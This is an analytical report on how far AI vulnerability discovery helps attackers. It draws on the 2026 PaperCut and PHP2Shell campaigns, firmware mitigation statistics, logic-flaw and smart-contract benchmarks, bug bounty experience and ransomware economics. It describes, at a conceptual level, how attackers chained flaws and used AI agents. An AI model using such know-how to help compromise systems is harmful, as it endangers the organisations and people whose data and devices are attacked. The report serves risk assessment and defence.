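The attacker didn't need a bug-finding model for any of this, since the flaws were public four days earlier. Exploiting PaperCut didn't require AI either. Greig notes that ransomware gangs and an Iranian state-backed group attacked earlier PaperCut flaws in 2023, when AI agents could not have run such a campaign. AI seems to have added speed and volume, enough for an attacker to hit hundreds of organisations before they had installed a patch that was a few days old. The harm is still unclear, because GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

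The campaign also shows why organisations hesitate to install patches immediately. PaperCut issued three emergency patches before releasing a fully tested version on 10 September. By then it had had to repair two regressions (faults in features that had worked before), according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026). A school that waited for the tested version would have been exposed for the campaign's first ten days.

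Other attackers are building similar systems. On 16 November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, an AI framework that autonomously turned flaws into working attacks in real operations (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Google's threat researchers have seen both criminals and state-linked groups adopt multi-agent frameworks to move through the stages of an intrusion faster. Like the PaperCut case, this is evidence that AI helps attackers exploit flaws, but it doesn't show how much AI helps them find new ones.

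### PHP2Shell, or why unpatched systems aren't always soft

The PaperCut servers were soft targets because they were unpatched and no mitigation blocked exploitation. An unpatched system can still have working mitigations, and in October 2026 a pair of flaws called PHP2Shell showed how much difference mitigations can make.

The flaws are in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and a large share of other websites. One corrupts memory, and together they can let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Technical details leaked before PHP released its fix on 21 October, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the fix came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

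One day after the fix came out, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed one. If every unpatched system were a soft target, attackers would have had about 41 million of them.

But nearly all of the early attacks seem to have failed. Two days after the fix, dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, that none of the attempts had succeeded. Most of the exploit code in circulation worked only in laboratory settings unlike normal PHP configurations, and address randomisation defeated it on ordinary servers. Researchers at the security company VulnCheck found a way around the randomisation, but described the work as "far from trivial" and knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same.

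Several early reports of success also proved unreliable. The security company Sophos retracted one. Palo Alto Networks linked the flaws to a breach at a European government agency, then withdrew the link because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Counts of "exploitation" in the first days after a disclosure often include attempts that could not have worked, so they are a poor measure of how many systems are soft targets.

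The protection didn't last long against capable attackers. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the first well-documented success came on a decoy server run by the AI company Perplexity, where an attacker read useful contents of memory and then ran code. By 29 October GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. But on 27 October, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the mass exploitation many had feared had not happened.

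The most serious known attack was a selective one. On 25 October the Israeli security company Dream found the files of a suspected Chinese operation against firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into an organisation's network. Many of these have a management page that runs on PHP. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attacker narrowed down the targets:

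| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Management page reachable from the internet | about 19,000 |
| Online and revealing their software version | about 5,000 |
| In four chosen countries and running a suitable version | 240 |
| Fully compromised | 25 |

The attacker took full control of about one in ten of the final 240 firewalls, and roughly one in 760 of those on the original list. The second figure understates how vulnerable the firewalls were, because the attacker chose to leave out most countries. But the attacker had to filter by software, because the exploit they had written specifically for this firewall relied on one version of PHP and on a generous memory limit that the manufacturer had set.

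The PHP flaws let the attacker run commands on the firewall, and the attacker then gained full control of it by using a separate flaw in the Linux kernel, public since May. The attacker went on to attack the Active Directory system of an organisation affiliated with the US government, stole login details and kept access to its network.

The firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, but the fixed versions that Recorded Future lists begin at 8.2. The owners therefore could not have protected themselves by installing PHP's own update, and depended on the firewall's manufacturer to adapt the fix. When a product contains another developer's software, the patch gap includes the manufacturer's delay as well as the customer's.

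The evidence that AI helped is circumstantial. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and had set up an AI attack platform that used Chinese models. About 40 scripts shared a style that suggested AI had helped write them. AI probably sped up the work, but the evidence doesn't show whether it designed the exploit or mostly wrote the supporting scripts, or whether the attacker could have succeeded without it.

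According to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), a small team of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years. An attacker who found it during that time would have had a zero-day affecting tens of millions of servers, with no patch limiting the time to exploit it. That is a real advantage, and a bug-finding model might have provided it. The attacker would still have had to defeat address randomisation on ordinary web servers, and on the firewalls would have needed a kernel flaw too.

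## Legacy systems and connected devices

Only the manufacturer could fix the firewalls in the PHP2Shell attack. The same is true of most connected devices, including home routers, cameras and the controllers that run factory machinery. Their firmware (built-in software) comes as one package from the manufacturer, and many manufacturers stop updating it while customers still use the device. Much of this firmware also lacks the mitigations that stopped most PHP2Shell attempts. A newly found bug in such a device can therefore take little further work to exploit, and the manufacturer may never fix it.

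### Why devices go without protection

The way companies make routers explains much of the neglect. According to *Router Security*, an older post on Schneier on Security, outside firms design most routers, well-known brands sell them under their own names, and the engineers then move on to other work, often leaving nobody to write patches.

Weak hardware explains only some of the missing mitigations. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) studied Linux-based devices, most of which are powerful enough to run the usual protections. It found that manufacturers often build firmware with automated tools that were slow to support mitigations. Manufacturers also copy compiled programs from one product to the next, so a program compiled without canaries ends up in every product that reuses it. Hardware was a real obstacle on devices with MIPS chips, which are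 common in routers. Until a change in 2016, Linux had to run code from the stack on these chips, so the stack couldn't be made non-executable.

Old versions of an operating system lack the protections that developers added later. Linux gained address randomisation for its kernel in version 4.6 on ARM chips and 4.7 on MIPS chips, but the security company Forescout found an industrial router whose latest firmware as of January 2024 still used version 3.10.

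The smallest devices, such as electronic locks, run on microcontrollers, simple chips that often lack the hardware for some mitigations. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) cites earlier studies that found canaries in fewer than 0.2% of microcontroller firmware samples. Only two of the 47 teams it examined in a competition to build secure devices had turned canaries on, and some participants didn't know the compiler offered them.

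### How common mitigations are

Yu and colleagues collected 18,020 firmware images (complete copies of a device's software) and could unpack 10,685 of them. They checked about three million compiled files from these images for common mitigations and compared the results with Debian, a standard version of Linux. Forescout's *Rough Around the Edges* covers fewer but newer devices. It examined the latest firmware for five industrial cellular routers, which connect equipment such as electrical substations to the internet.

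Both studies report the share of programs with each mitigation, not the share of devices. One router contains many programs, and some may be protected while others aren't.

| Software | Non-executable stack | Stack canaries | Supports address randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian desktop Linux (Yu and colleagues) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 94.0% |
| All embedded devices (Yu and colleagues) | 76.2% | 29.7% | 11.6% |
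| Routers only (Yu and colleagues) | 58.5% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Five industrial routers (Forescout) | 100% | 35% | 2.5% |

The 29.7% figure for canaries makes embedded devices look better protected than most of them are. Two makers of network storage, QNAP and Synology, supplied more than half of the files, and without them the figure falls to 3.3%. Canary use also varied widely by manufacturer, from 81.5% of files at AVM, a German router maker, to none at 11 others.

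Nearly all the main programs in the five industrial routers stayed at a fixed address in memory, which helps attackers. The 75% of files that support address randomisation in Forescout's summary is higher than the 2.5% in the table because it includes shared libraries, which have to be movable in memory anyway.

Forescout concluded that on three of the five routers, an attacker could very probably turn a buffer overflow in almost any program into code execution. The other two had newer components and used canaries in most programs. Five routers are too few to show whether the industry has improved since 2022, and Yu and colleagues had found no clear improvement in ordinary programs over time.

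Mitigations are missing from PC and server firmware as well as from cheap gadgets. Binarly (2025) scanned 5,477 recent images of UEFI firmware, which starts up the machine, and found that the vast majority lacked basic protections such as canaries.

### Command injection

Some device bugs don't require an attacker to manipulate memory. Suppose a camera has a settings page for testing its internet connection. The owner types in an address, and the camera pastes it into a command for its operating system. If the camera doesn't check the input, an attacker can enter text that the operating system runs as another command.

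This is called command injection. As with logic flaws, memory protections don't stop it, and an accurate description of the bug often gives an attacker most of what the exploit needs. A memory bug, by contrast, takes further work to exploit even on an unprotected device. The main remaining obstacle to command injection may be a login page in front of the vulnerable setting, but some devices also have flaws that let an attacker skip the login.

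Stack overflows, command injections and missing login checks are common enough in connected devices that all three appear in *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce 30 known device flaws, mostly in routers.

### Tests of AI on device software

In early 2026 Forescout tested eight AI models on OpenNDS, open-source software that many routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show guests a login page. Forescout chose an old version in which it had already found serious flaws by hand, and removed several of the easier flaws. It asked each model five times to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely.

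Claude Opus 4.6 found a real vulnerability in three of its five runs. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 each succeeded once, and the other five models found none, so only five of the 40 runs succeeded. Four of the models reported false vulnerabilities in every run. But one of Opus 4.6's finds was a command injection that Forescout's own researchers had missed and that was still present in the latest version.

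Forescout then searched the latest version with RAPTOR, a set of AI agents that use conventional code-scanning tools. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and dismissed 66 of them itself. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of OpenNDS and confirmed two: a buffer overflow and a set of memory leaks that could exhaust a device's memory within minutes. A customised search found a second command injection, bringing the total to four new vulnerabilities.

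For some models, finding bugs may have been harder than exploiting them. Kimi K2.5 wrote working exploits for both of Forescout's practice exercises but found no real vulnerabilities in OpenNDS. The exercises were simple and came from a public hacking game, so solutions may have been in its training data. Still, if an attacker's model can exploit simple bugs but can't find them, a better bug finder could help that attacker a great deal against poorly protected devices.

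OpenNDS is easier to search for bugs than most device software because its source code is public. *Mjolnir* (2026) names several AI systems that look for bugs in compiled firmware rather than source code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes such work on small but real embedded firmware. When researchers simply asked an agent to point out vulnerabilities, it produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong. It did better when it first identified the open-source projects inside the firmware, looked up their known flaws, and checked whether the manufacturer's old copy still had them. The agent also needed people to help with testing, and at one point asked them to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic.

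Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *VEXAIoT*, built agents that find vulnerabilities in connected devices and also attack them. They tested the agents on systems that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how often the agents would succeed against products people own.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models like Mythos Preview are probably weakest on industrial systems and older embedded software, because their training data included less of it. An attacker who knows the equipment well could make up for this weakness. If the paper is right, AI may help novices least with the software that has the fewest protections.

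### The FreeBSD case

Missing protections can also shorten an attack on a system with active developers. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD's file-sharing server did not have to get past a canary or randomised kernel addresses. The model still had to build the attack from fragments of the kernel's code. It also had to work out the machine's identifier and roughly when the file server had started, both of which the server could reveal to anyone who queried it.

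The model produced a working exploit after several hours of scanning, with no human help beyond the initial request. Carlini and colleagues add that an outside security company got the much weaker Opus 4.6 to exploit the same bug with human guidance. The missing protections therefore probably make this attack possible for a wider range of attackers.

FreeBSD (2026) published a fix for every supported version on 26 March. In its advisory, it says that attackers can trigger the overflow without logging in, but then calls the person who could run code an "authenticated user". The developer markj (2026), in the note attached to the *rpcsec_gss* fix, agrees with Anthropic that no login was necessary. Although the fix covered every supported version, a machine's kernel was vulnerable only if it had loaded an optional module for secure logins to the file server.

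FreeBSD users could remove the flaw by installing the update and restarting. If a router that its manufacturer no longer updates had a similar flaw, the owner would have to replace the router.

### What the attacker still has to do

An attacker needs a copy of a device's software before searching it for bugs. Many manufacturers offer firmware for download, but Yu and colleagues couldn't unpack 41% of the firmware images they collected, often because the software was encrypted or didn't use Linux. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes how its researchers read the firmware of a discontinued security device from a memory chip. They then tried to download a newer version, but the update servers were offline. They eventually found what they believed was the latest version inside copies of the device's phone app.

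The attacker then has to find out which models and versions have the bug. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, ran 54 known exploits against firmware from 566 models of router and camera. They ran the firmware in software that imitates the devices, which worked for only 3,569 of the 9,156 firmware images they had collected. At least one exploit worked on some version of 312 models, and 290 models had a vulnerability that nobody had publicly linked to them. A bug found in one router may therefore be useful against many others.

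However, moving an exploit from one device model to another can take more work. Tay and colleagues confirmed 2,191 combinations of exploit and firmware image, but the exploit ran a command in only 393 of them and caused a crash that matched the known flaw in the rest. Some of the exploits may have been designed only to cause a crash, but an attacker who wanted control would have to do further work on many of these devices.

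An attacker also has to be able to reach the device. A home router is connected directly to the internet, but a camera behind it usually accepts connections only from the home network unless the owner has opened it to outsiders. An attacker may first have to break into the router or a computer on that network. Industrial controllers are often on separate internal networks, and an attacker who can't get into the network can't exploit a bug in the controller.

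Causing physical damage through industrial equipment requires more knowledge. A controller might open a valve when a number in its memory exceeds a limit, but the attacker needs to know which number, what the valve does and which safety systems would respond. *PLC-BinX* (2026) explains that controllers from different makers use different program formats, and that only the part of the program written for a particular site shows what the controller is meant to do there. Its example is Stuxnet, malware that changed how centrifuges ran while hiding the abnormal behaviour from their operators. Using AI to find a flaw in the controller would not have given the attackers the knowledge of centrifuges they needed.

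### What attackers gain, and what they already have

Most people who hijack routers don't need this specialised knowledge. They add the routers to botnets, networks of compromised machines that they can use to flood websites with traffic or hide where other attacks come from. One router adds little to a botnet, so attackers need a lot of them and don't much care whose they are.

VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) studied 181 vulnerabilities that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, all in routers, firewalls and similar equipment. Of these, 42.5% affected products that were definitely or probably no longer supported. Botnets were known to use 35 of the flaws. VulnCheck's chart shows 21 of those (60%) in such products, though the figure in its text is 65%. Ransomware gangs used seven other flaws, all in business equipment.

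Attackers can use the same flaw for years. Exploit code for one D-Link router had been public since July 2015, but the flaw had no official identifier until mid-2025, when VulnCheck assigned one because attackers were using it. In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on the risks of unsupported equipment at the edge of networks.

Installing the latest update often doesn't help either. Tay and colleagues found 181 device models that were still vulnerable to a known exploit when running their newest firmware, with no public warning that the flaw affected them. They estimated that about 1.04 million of these devices were reachable on the internet in spring 2025.

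Default passwords have also been enough for large attacks. The Mirai botnet spread in 2016 by trying factory passwords on cameras and routers. Such attacks are getting harder on newer equipment. All five industrial routers that Forescout examined came with default passwords, but at least four required the owner to change them at first use. Attackers can still log in without exploiting a bug on old devices whose owners never changed the password.

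AI bug discovery currently adds little for an attacker who only wants a large botnet, because so many known exploits are already available. It would help more against device models that have no known exploit. None of the 54 exploits worked on 254 of the device models that Tay and colleagues tested, including all 34 from TP-Link, although the 54 are only a small sample of known device flaws.

Attackers do sometimes use flaws missing from the public record. VulnCheck assigned identifiers to 18 of the 181 flaws after it or its partners saw attackers exploiting them. Some, like the D-Link flaw, had been public for years, but in many cases the attack on a decoy device was the first sign that the flaw existed. If AI made such flaws easy to find, attackers could also target less common models. When the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, each new flaw would stay useful until the owner replaced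 the device.

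## Logic flaws in web applications

Web applications are programs that people use through a browser, such as online banks, shops and booking systems. Attackers can exploit many of their flaws without corrupting memory. The claim that discovery alone gives attackers uplift is strongest for these flaws, because an attacker who understands one often has little left to work out before exploiting it.

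### An unchecked record number

One example of a logic flaw is a clinic's booking server that doesn't check whether a patient is allowed to see a record before sending it. When a patient logs in and opens their X-rays, the browser requests record 4017. If the patient changes the number to 4018, the server sends somebody else's X-rays.

Anyone who learns that the records page doesn't check who owns a record knows to try other record numbers, and a short script could request them one after another.

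None of the protections that made the image bug hard to exploit helps here. The canary stays intact because nothing overflows. The attacker supplies no instructions for non-executable memory to block, and the program makes only the jumps its developers intended. A sandbox doesn't help either, because the records page needs access to the patient database. Long, random record numbers would help somewhat, since the attacker would have to learn each number first.

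A mistaken trust assumption works in a similar way. The server might skip the login for any request labelled as coming from the clinic's front desk, and an attacker who learned about the label could add it to their own requests. Injection flaws in web applications resemble the command injections in routers and cameras, but the visitor's text often ends up in a database query.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission flaw, since fixed, in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Graylog let users create access tokens, which work like passwords, for their own accounts. It checked whether the user was allowed to create a token, but not whose account the token was for. An ordinary user could therefore get a token with an administrator's powers by sending a normal request with the administrator's ID in it.

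The server's reply to that request looked the same as its reply to a legitimate one, so a tool that looks for crashes or error messages would have missed the flaw. To find it, somebody had to know what rule Graylog was supposed to enforce. Finding the flaw was most of the difficulty, so better discovery could matter a lot for flaws of this kind. If an attacker has an 80% chance of completing the remaining steps, raising the chance of finding a flaw from 20% to 80% raises the success rate from 16% to 64%. In the earlier example, where the chance of completing those steps was 5%, the same improvement raised the success rate only from 1% to 4%.

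### The two-factor bypass Google reported in May 2026

On 11 May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that prominent cybercriminals were planning mass exploitation together. Among their exploits, Google found a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The script targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a browser. Google did not name the tool or the criminals.

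The flaw was a mistaken trust assumption. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second factor.

The attackers still needed a valid username and password for each system, and this flaw would have been no help without them. Criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, and two-factor authentication exists largely to make such passwords useless, so a gang that already had the right ones would have gained a great deal from the flaw.

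Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script had tutorial-style explanations, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have spotted the exception and asked a model to write the exploit.

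Google also argues that language models are good at finding this kind of flaw. Fuzzers look for crashes, and conventional code scanners look for places where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. But a language model can analyze the code that enforces two-factor authentication and identify an exception that defeats its purpose. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

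Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says its intervention may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the maker issued a patch and that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the exploit anyway. If so, even a simple logic flaw took some care to exploit. AI apparently wrote the exploit as well, so the case isn't an example of discovery alone.

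John Hultquist, chief analyst in Google's threat group, said there were probably many more AI-developed zero-days that nobody had traced, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. But in November he said attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, only much faster (quoted in Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

In an authorised test in October, an AI agent from the security company Reflectiz used an even simpler attack. It got past an insurer's live login by having the one-time code sent to its own inbox, according to The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026).

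### Benchmarks of web flaws

AI agents still miss most logic flaws in the newest benchmark. Yang and colleagues built 132 tasks from real flaws published between January 2025 and March 2026 in open-source applications. They changed the applications' names and other identifying details so that agents couldn't rely on remembered answers. Each agent got the access an attacker would have started with, such as a low-level account, and had 20 minutes and $5 to find the flaw. In half of the attempts, the agent could also read the source code. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, so the scores measure discovery and exploitation together.

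| Model | Running application only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |

GLM 5.2 did almost as well as GPT-5.4 on logic flaws, though the slightly older GLM-5.1 was far behind GPT-5.4 on the memory bugs in ExploitGym. Logic flaws may therefore be within reach of a wider range of models, including ones that attackers can run without a provider's safeguards.

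The most common reason for failure, at 35%, was that the agent didn't identify which users should be barred from which actions. Gitea, a platform for sharing code, is supposed to hide unpublished releases from collaborators who have read-only access. GPT-5.4 found four genuine defects in Gitea but didn't identify that these collaborators shouldn't see the release. Those four defects didn't count towards its score, so the scores understate how many flaws an attacker might find.

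Sometimes an agent found the flaw but didn't exploit it. Kimi K2.6 found that a function for stopping another program's tasks didn't check who owned the task, but it never tried the function on another user's task. A person reading that finding would have known what to try. For flaws like this, a model that only finds bugs could give a human attacker nearly everything they need.

Extra time helped little. Yang and colleagues ran a second test on ten flaws that none of the six models had solved, adding two newer models and allowing an hour and $50 per attempt. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the strongest models would do.

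Restoring the applications' names on 20 of the tasks raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. Attackers often know what software a target runs, so the higher figure may be more realistic for well-known products. But some of the gain came from knowledge of past vulnerabilities, which may not help find new flaws, and a custom-built site has no familiar name to recognise.

Scores on an older benchmark are much higher. *CVE-Bench* tests whether agents can exploit 40 known, critical vulnerabilities in web applications, and the best agents in the original 2025 study scored up to 13%. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a listing of published results, reports a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Memorization may account for part of that rise, because the flaws and the software's names are public.

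A thorough search can also make up for a weaker model. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, describes a test on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The application contained an unpublished flaw that a logged-in user could exploit. An autonomous agent system missed the flaw after almost 12 hours, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A model running on the researcher's own computer found it every time, because a simple program made it read the code file by file. A later search of another application, myVesta, found a new command injection in less than eight hours. Exploiting that flaw also required a login.

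### AI in bug bounty programmes

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. When AI is tested through these programmes, it works on live websites, usually without the source code, and the company decides whether each report is valid.

In 2025 the AI system XBOW reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for many companies. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says that the system submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and that the company's staff reviewed them first to comply with HackerOne's rules. When it was written, companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as merely informative, and many of the rest were awaiting a decision.

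About one in five of XBOW's reports was a duplicate. An attacker may still be able to use a flaw that someone else has reported, but the company already knows about it and may fix it soon. XBOW mostly lists familiar types of flaw, such as SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query), rather than mistakes in the rules of one company's application.

XBOW checks each finding automatically, often with an ordinary program. If the system reports that it can run code in a visitor's browser, for example, the program opens the page and checks whether the code runs. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to such checks and warns against trusting a language model's report that a vulnerability exists.

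Two bounty hunters, Joseph Thacker and a partner known as JD, faced similar problems. PentesterLab reports that they spent five months building a bot that found 126 vulnerabilities. Companies accepted or were still assessing 77 of them, and 35 were duplicates. About 80% of the bot's raw findings were false, and adding a second agent to disprove them reduced the false share only to about 60%.

The hunters improved their bot most by helping it stay logged in. At one point it was using 80% of its computing budget to try to log in. After the hunters dedicated a physical computer to keeping its sessions open, the bot began to reach the missing permission checks that accounted for much of the serious damage it could demonstrate. An attacker who wants to find such flaws at scale also has to keep a bot logged in.

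HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says AI finds familiar types of bug at scale but is less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone could abuse. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that 72% of researchers in a HackerOne survey named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. HackerOne relies on human researchers, so Sprague has an interest in stressing AI's limits, but Google's findings and the benchmark results are consistent with her view. Google's May report says frontier models struggle with complex permission rules in large organisations, though they are good at spotting simple exceptions like the one in the two-factor case.

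AI has flooded bug bounty programmes with false reports. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says that the ratio of valid to invalid reports has fallen sharply, and that curl stopped paying rewards in January 2026. A criminal using a poor bug-finding model would have to sort through similar false reports.

### Smart contracts

A flaw in a smart contract can earn a thief money directly, unlike stolen patient records. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency without human approval, and their code is often public. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a currency exchange built on smart contracts, by exploiting an error in how the contracts rounded numbers.

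Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write a script that makes money from it on a simulated blockchain. Ten models, with eight tries each, exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. They took $4.6 million from the contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, and 92% of that came from two contracts.

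All these contracts were known to be vulnerable, so Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One was in a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. The developers had forgotten to make it read-only, so it credited the user with extra tokens every time someone called it. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left a profit of about $109 per flaw. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

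By May 2026 the results were much stronger. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of the year, again with eight tries each. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. Across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months. A few contracts holding large sums can make up most of such totals, so the doubling time is a poor guide to how quickly the models' skills improved.

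Finding a flaw in a smart contract is not always enough to profit from it. In EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two blockchain companies, agents detected at most 45.6% of the flaws but exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, which suggested that discovery was the main obstacle. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts at a complete, profitable attack failed.

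The difference from SCONE-bench is partly due to how much help the agents got. Peng and colleagues made agents look up the blockchain's state and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. The original SCONE-bench supplied details of each contract's holdings, a tool for finding the best exchange route and a million units of currency to start with. Peng and colleagues also ran their tests in early March, before Mythos Preview. The results suggest that weaker models could often find a contract's flaw but not profit from it, and that a stronger model with good tools can do both.

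### What can still stop the attack

Many logic flaws exist on only one website, because a company wrote the code for its own use. An attacker who finds such a flaw gets one victim, whereas a flaw in the clinics' booking server would give them up to three thousand. The code of a custom-built site is also usually private. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded in 18% of attempts with the source code and 11% without it. AI makes it easier to search for flaws that affect a single site, but the attacker still needs a site that holds something worth stealing.

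The attacker may also need an account. Anyone can register with an online shop, but an insurer's staff system is another matter.

A web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the application, can block some attacks before the owner fixes the flaw. Wordfence (2026), which protects sites built with WordPress, says paying customers get protection against newly reported flaws in real time, while free users wait 30 days. Firewall rules work best when an attack looks unusual, as many injection attacks do, but a request for another user's record looks like any other request. *BACGUARD* (2026), a system for blocking such requests, needs information about who owns each record to detect them effectively.

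Monitoring can catch what a firewall misses. It may not detect a patient opening another patient's record once, but it should flag an account that requests thousands of records in an hour. An attacker who slows down to avoid attention steals less before someone fixes the flaw.

A company that runs its own web application can fix a logic flaw very quickly by adding the missing check on its server, which protects every user at once, with no patch gap. The booking server's maker can't do this, because each clinic runs its own copy. A late response helps least with smart contracts, because a theft is often instant and irreversible.

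## Whether finding bugs is what holds attackers back

A thief with a working attack on a smart contract can take the money within seconds. A ransomware gang that breaks into a clinic still has weeks of work ahead and can handle only a limited number of victims at a time. If such gangs already have more usable flaws than they have time to exploit, finding more will add little to the harm they do.

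### A campaign's slowest step

Imagine a ransomware gang whose exploits work against 800 organisations. Each month its staff can run 30 intrusions, and its negotiators can handle 12 victims. In the simplest model, the gang's monthly output is the smallest of these numbers:

victims extorted = min(victims within reach, intrusions staff can run, victims negotiators can handle) = min(800, 30, 12) = 12

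A bug-finding model that let the gang reach ten times as many victims would leave its output at min(8,000, 30, 12) = 12. Hiring enough negotiators to handle 24 victims would double the output without any new bugs.

By contrast, a company that sells phone spyware to governments has customers who already know whom they want to spy on, but it can't serve them without a chain of exploits that works on current phones. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that attacks on browsers generally need such a chain too. If the phone's maker fixes one bug in the chain, the company can be left with no working spyware until it finds a replacement. Its staff already know how to write exploits, so a model that only finds bugs could help it a great deal.

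In some respects, the model understates what the ransomware gang could gain from AI bug discovery. With 8,000 organisations to choose from, the gang could pick richer victims and earn more from the same 12 negotiations. It could also reassign anyone who had been looking for bugs to work on intrusions. A private zero-day would give it victims that rival gangs couldn't reach with the same flaw, which matters more as the number of gangs grows.

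Automation can also change which step is slowest, so finding bugs helps attackers more once they have automated everything else. In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents did most of the work of breaking into hundreds of organisations. If agents let the imaginary gang run 3,000 intrusions a month and negotiate with 1,500 victims, it would be limited by the 800 organisations within reach, and new bugs would directly raise its output.

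### Getting paid

Most ransomware victims don't pay. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers roughly the year to late 2025, found that 69% refused and that the median payment had fallen from $150,000 to $139,875. *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware* (Palmer, 2026) cites a Sophos survey with a higher payment rate, 48%, among victims whose data the attackers had encrypted. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026.

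Refusing to pay limits a gang's earnings more than the harm it does, because a clinic that won't pay still loses days of work. WannaCry, an extreme case, caused more than $4 billion in losses according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, although victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. The worm spread by itself, so nobody had to run each intrusion. An attacker who wants to cause damage and has a similar exploit may well be limited by the number of vulnerable machines.

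Gangs also don't have to do every step themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), based on intrusions the company investigated in 2025, describes groups that break into many organisations and then sell or pass on the access. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attack began with an earlier break-in of this kind. The median time between the first break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which suggests that suppliers now work directly with the gangs. A bug-finding model might help a supplier more than a gang, but the supplier still needs gangs with time to use the access.

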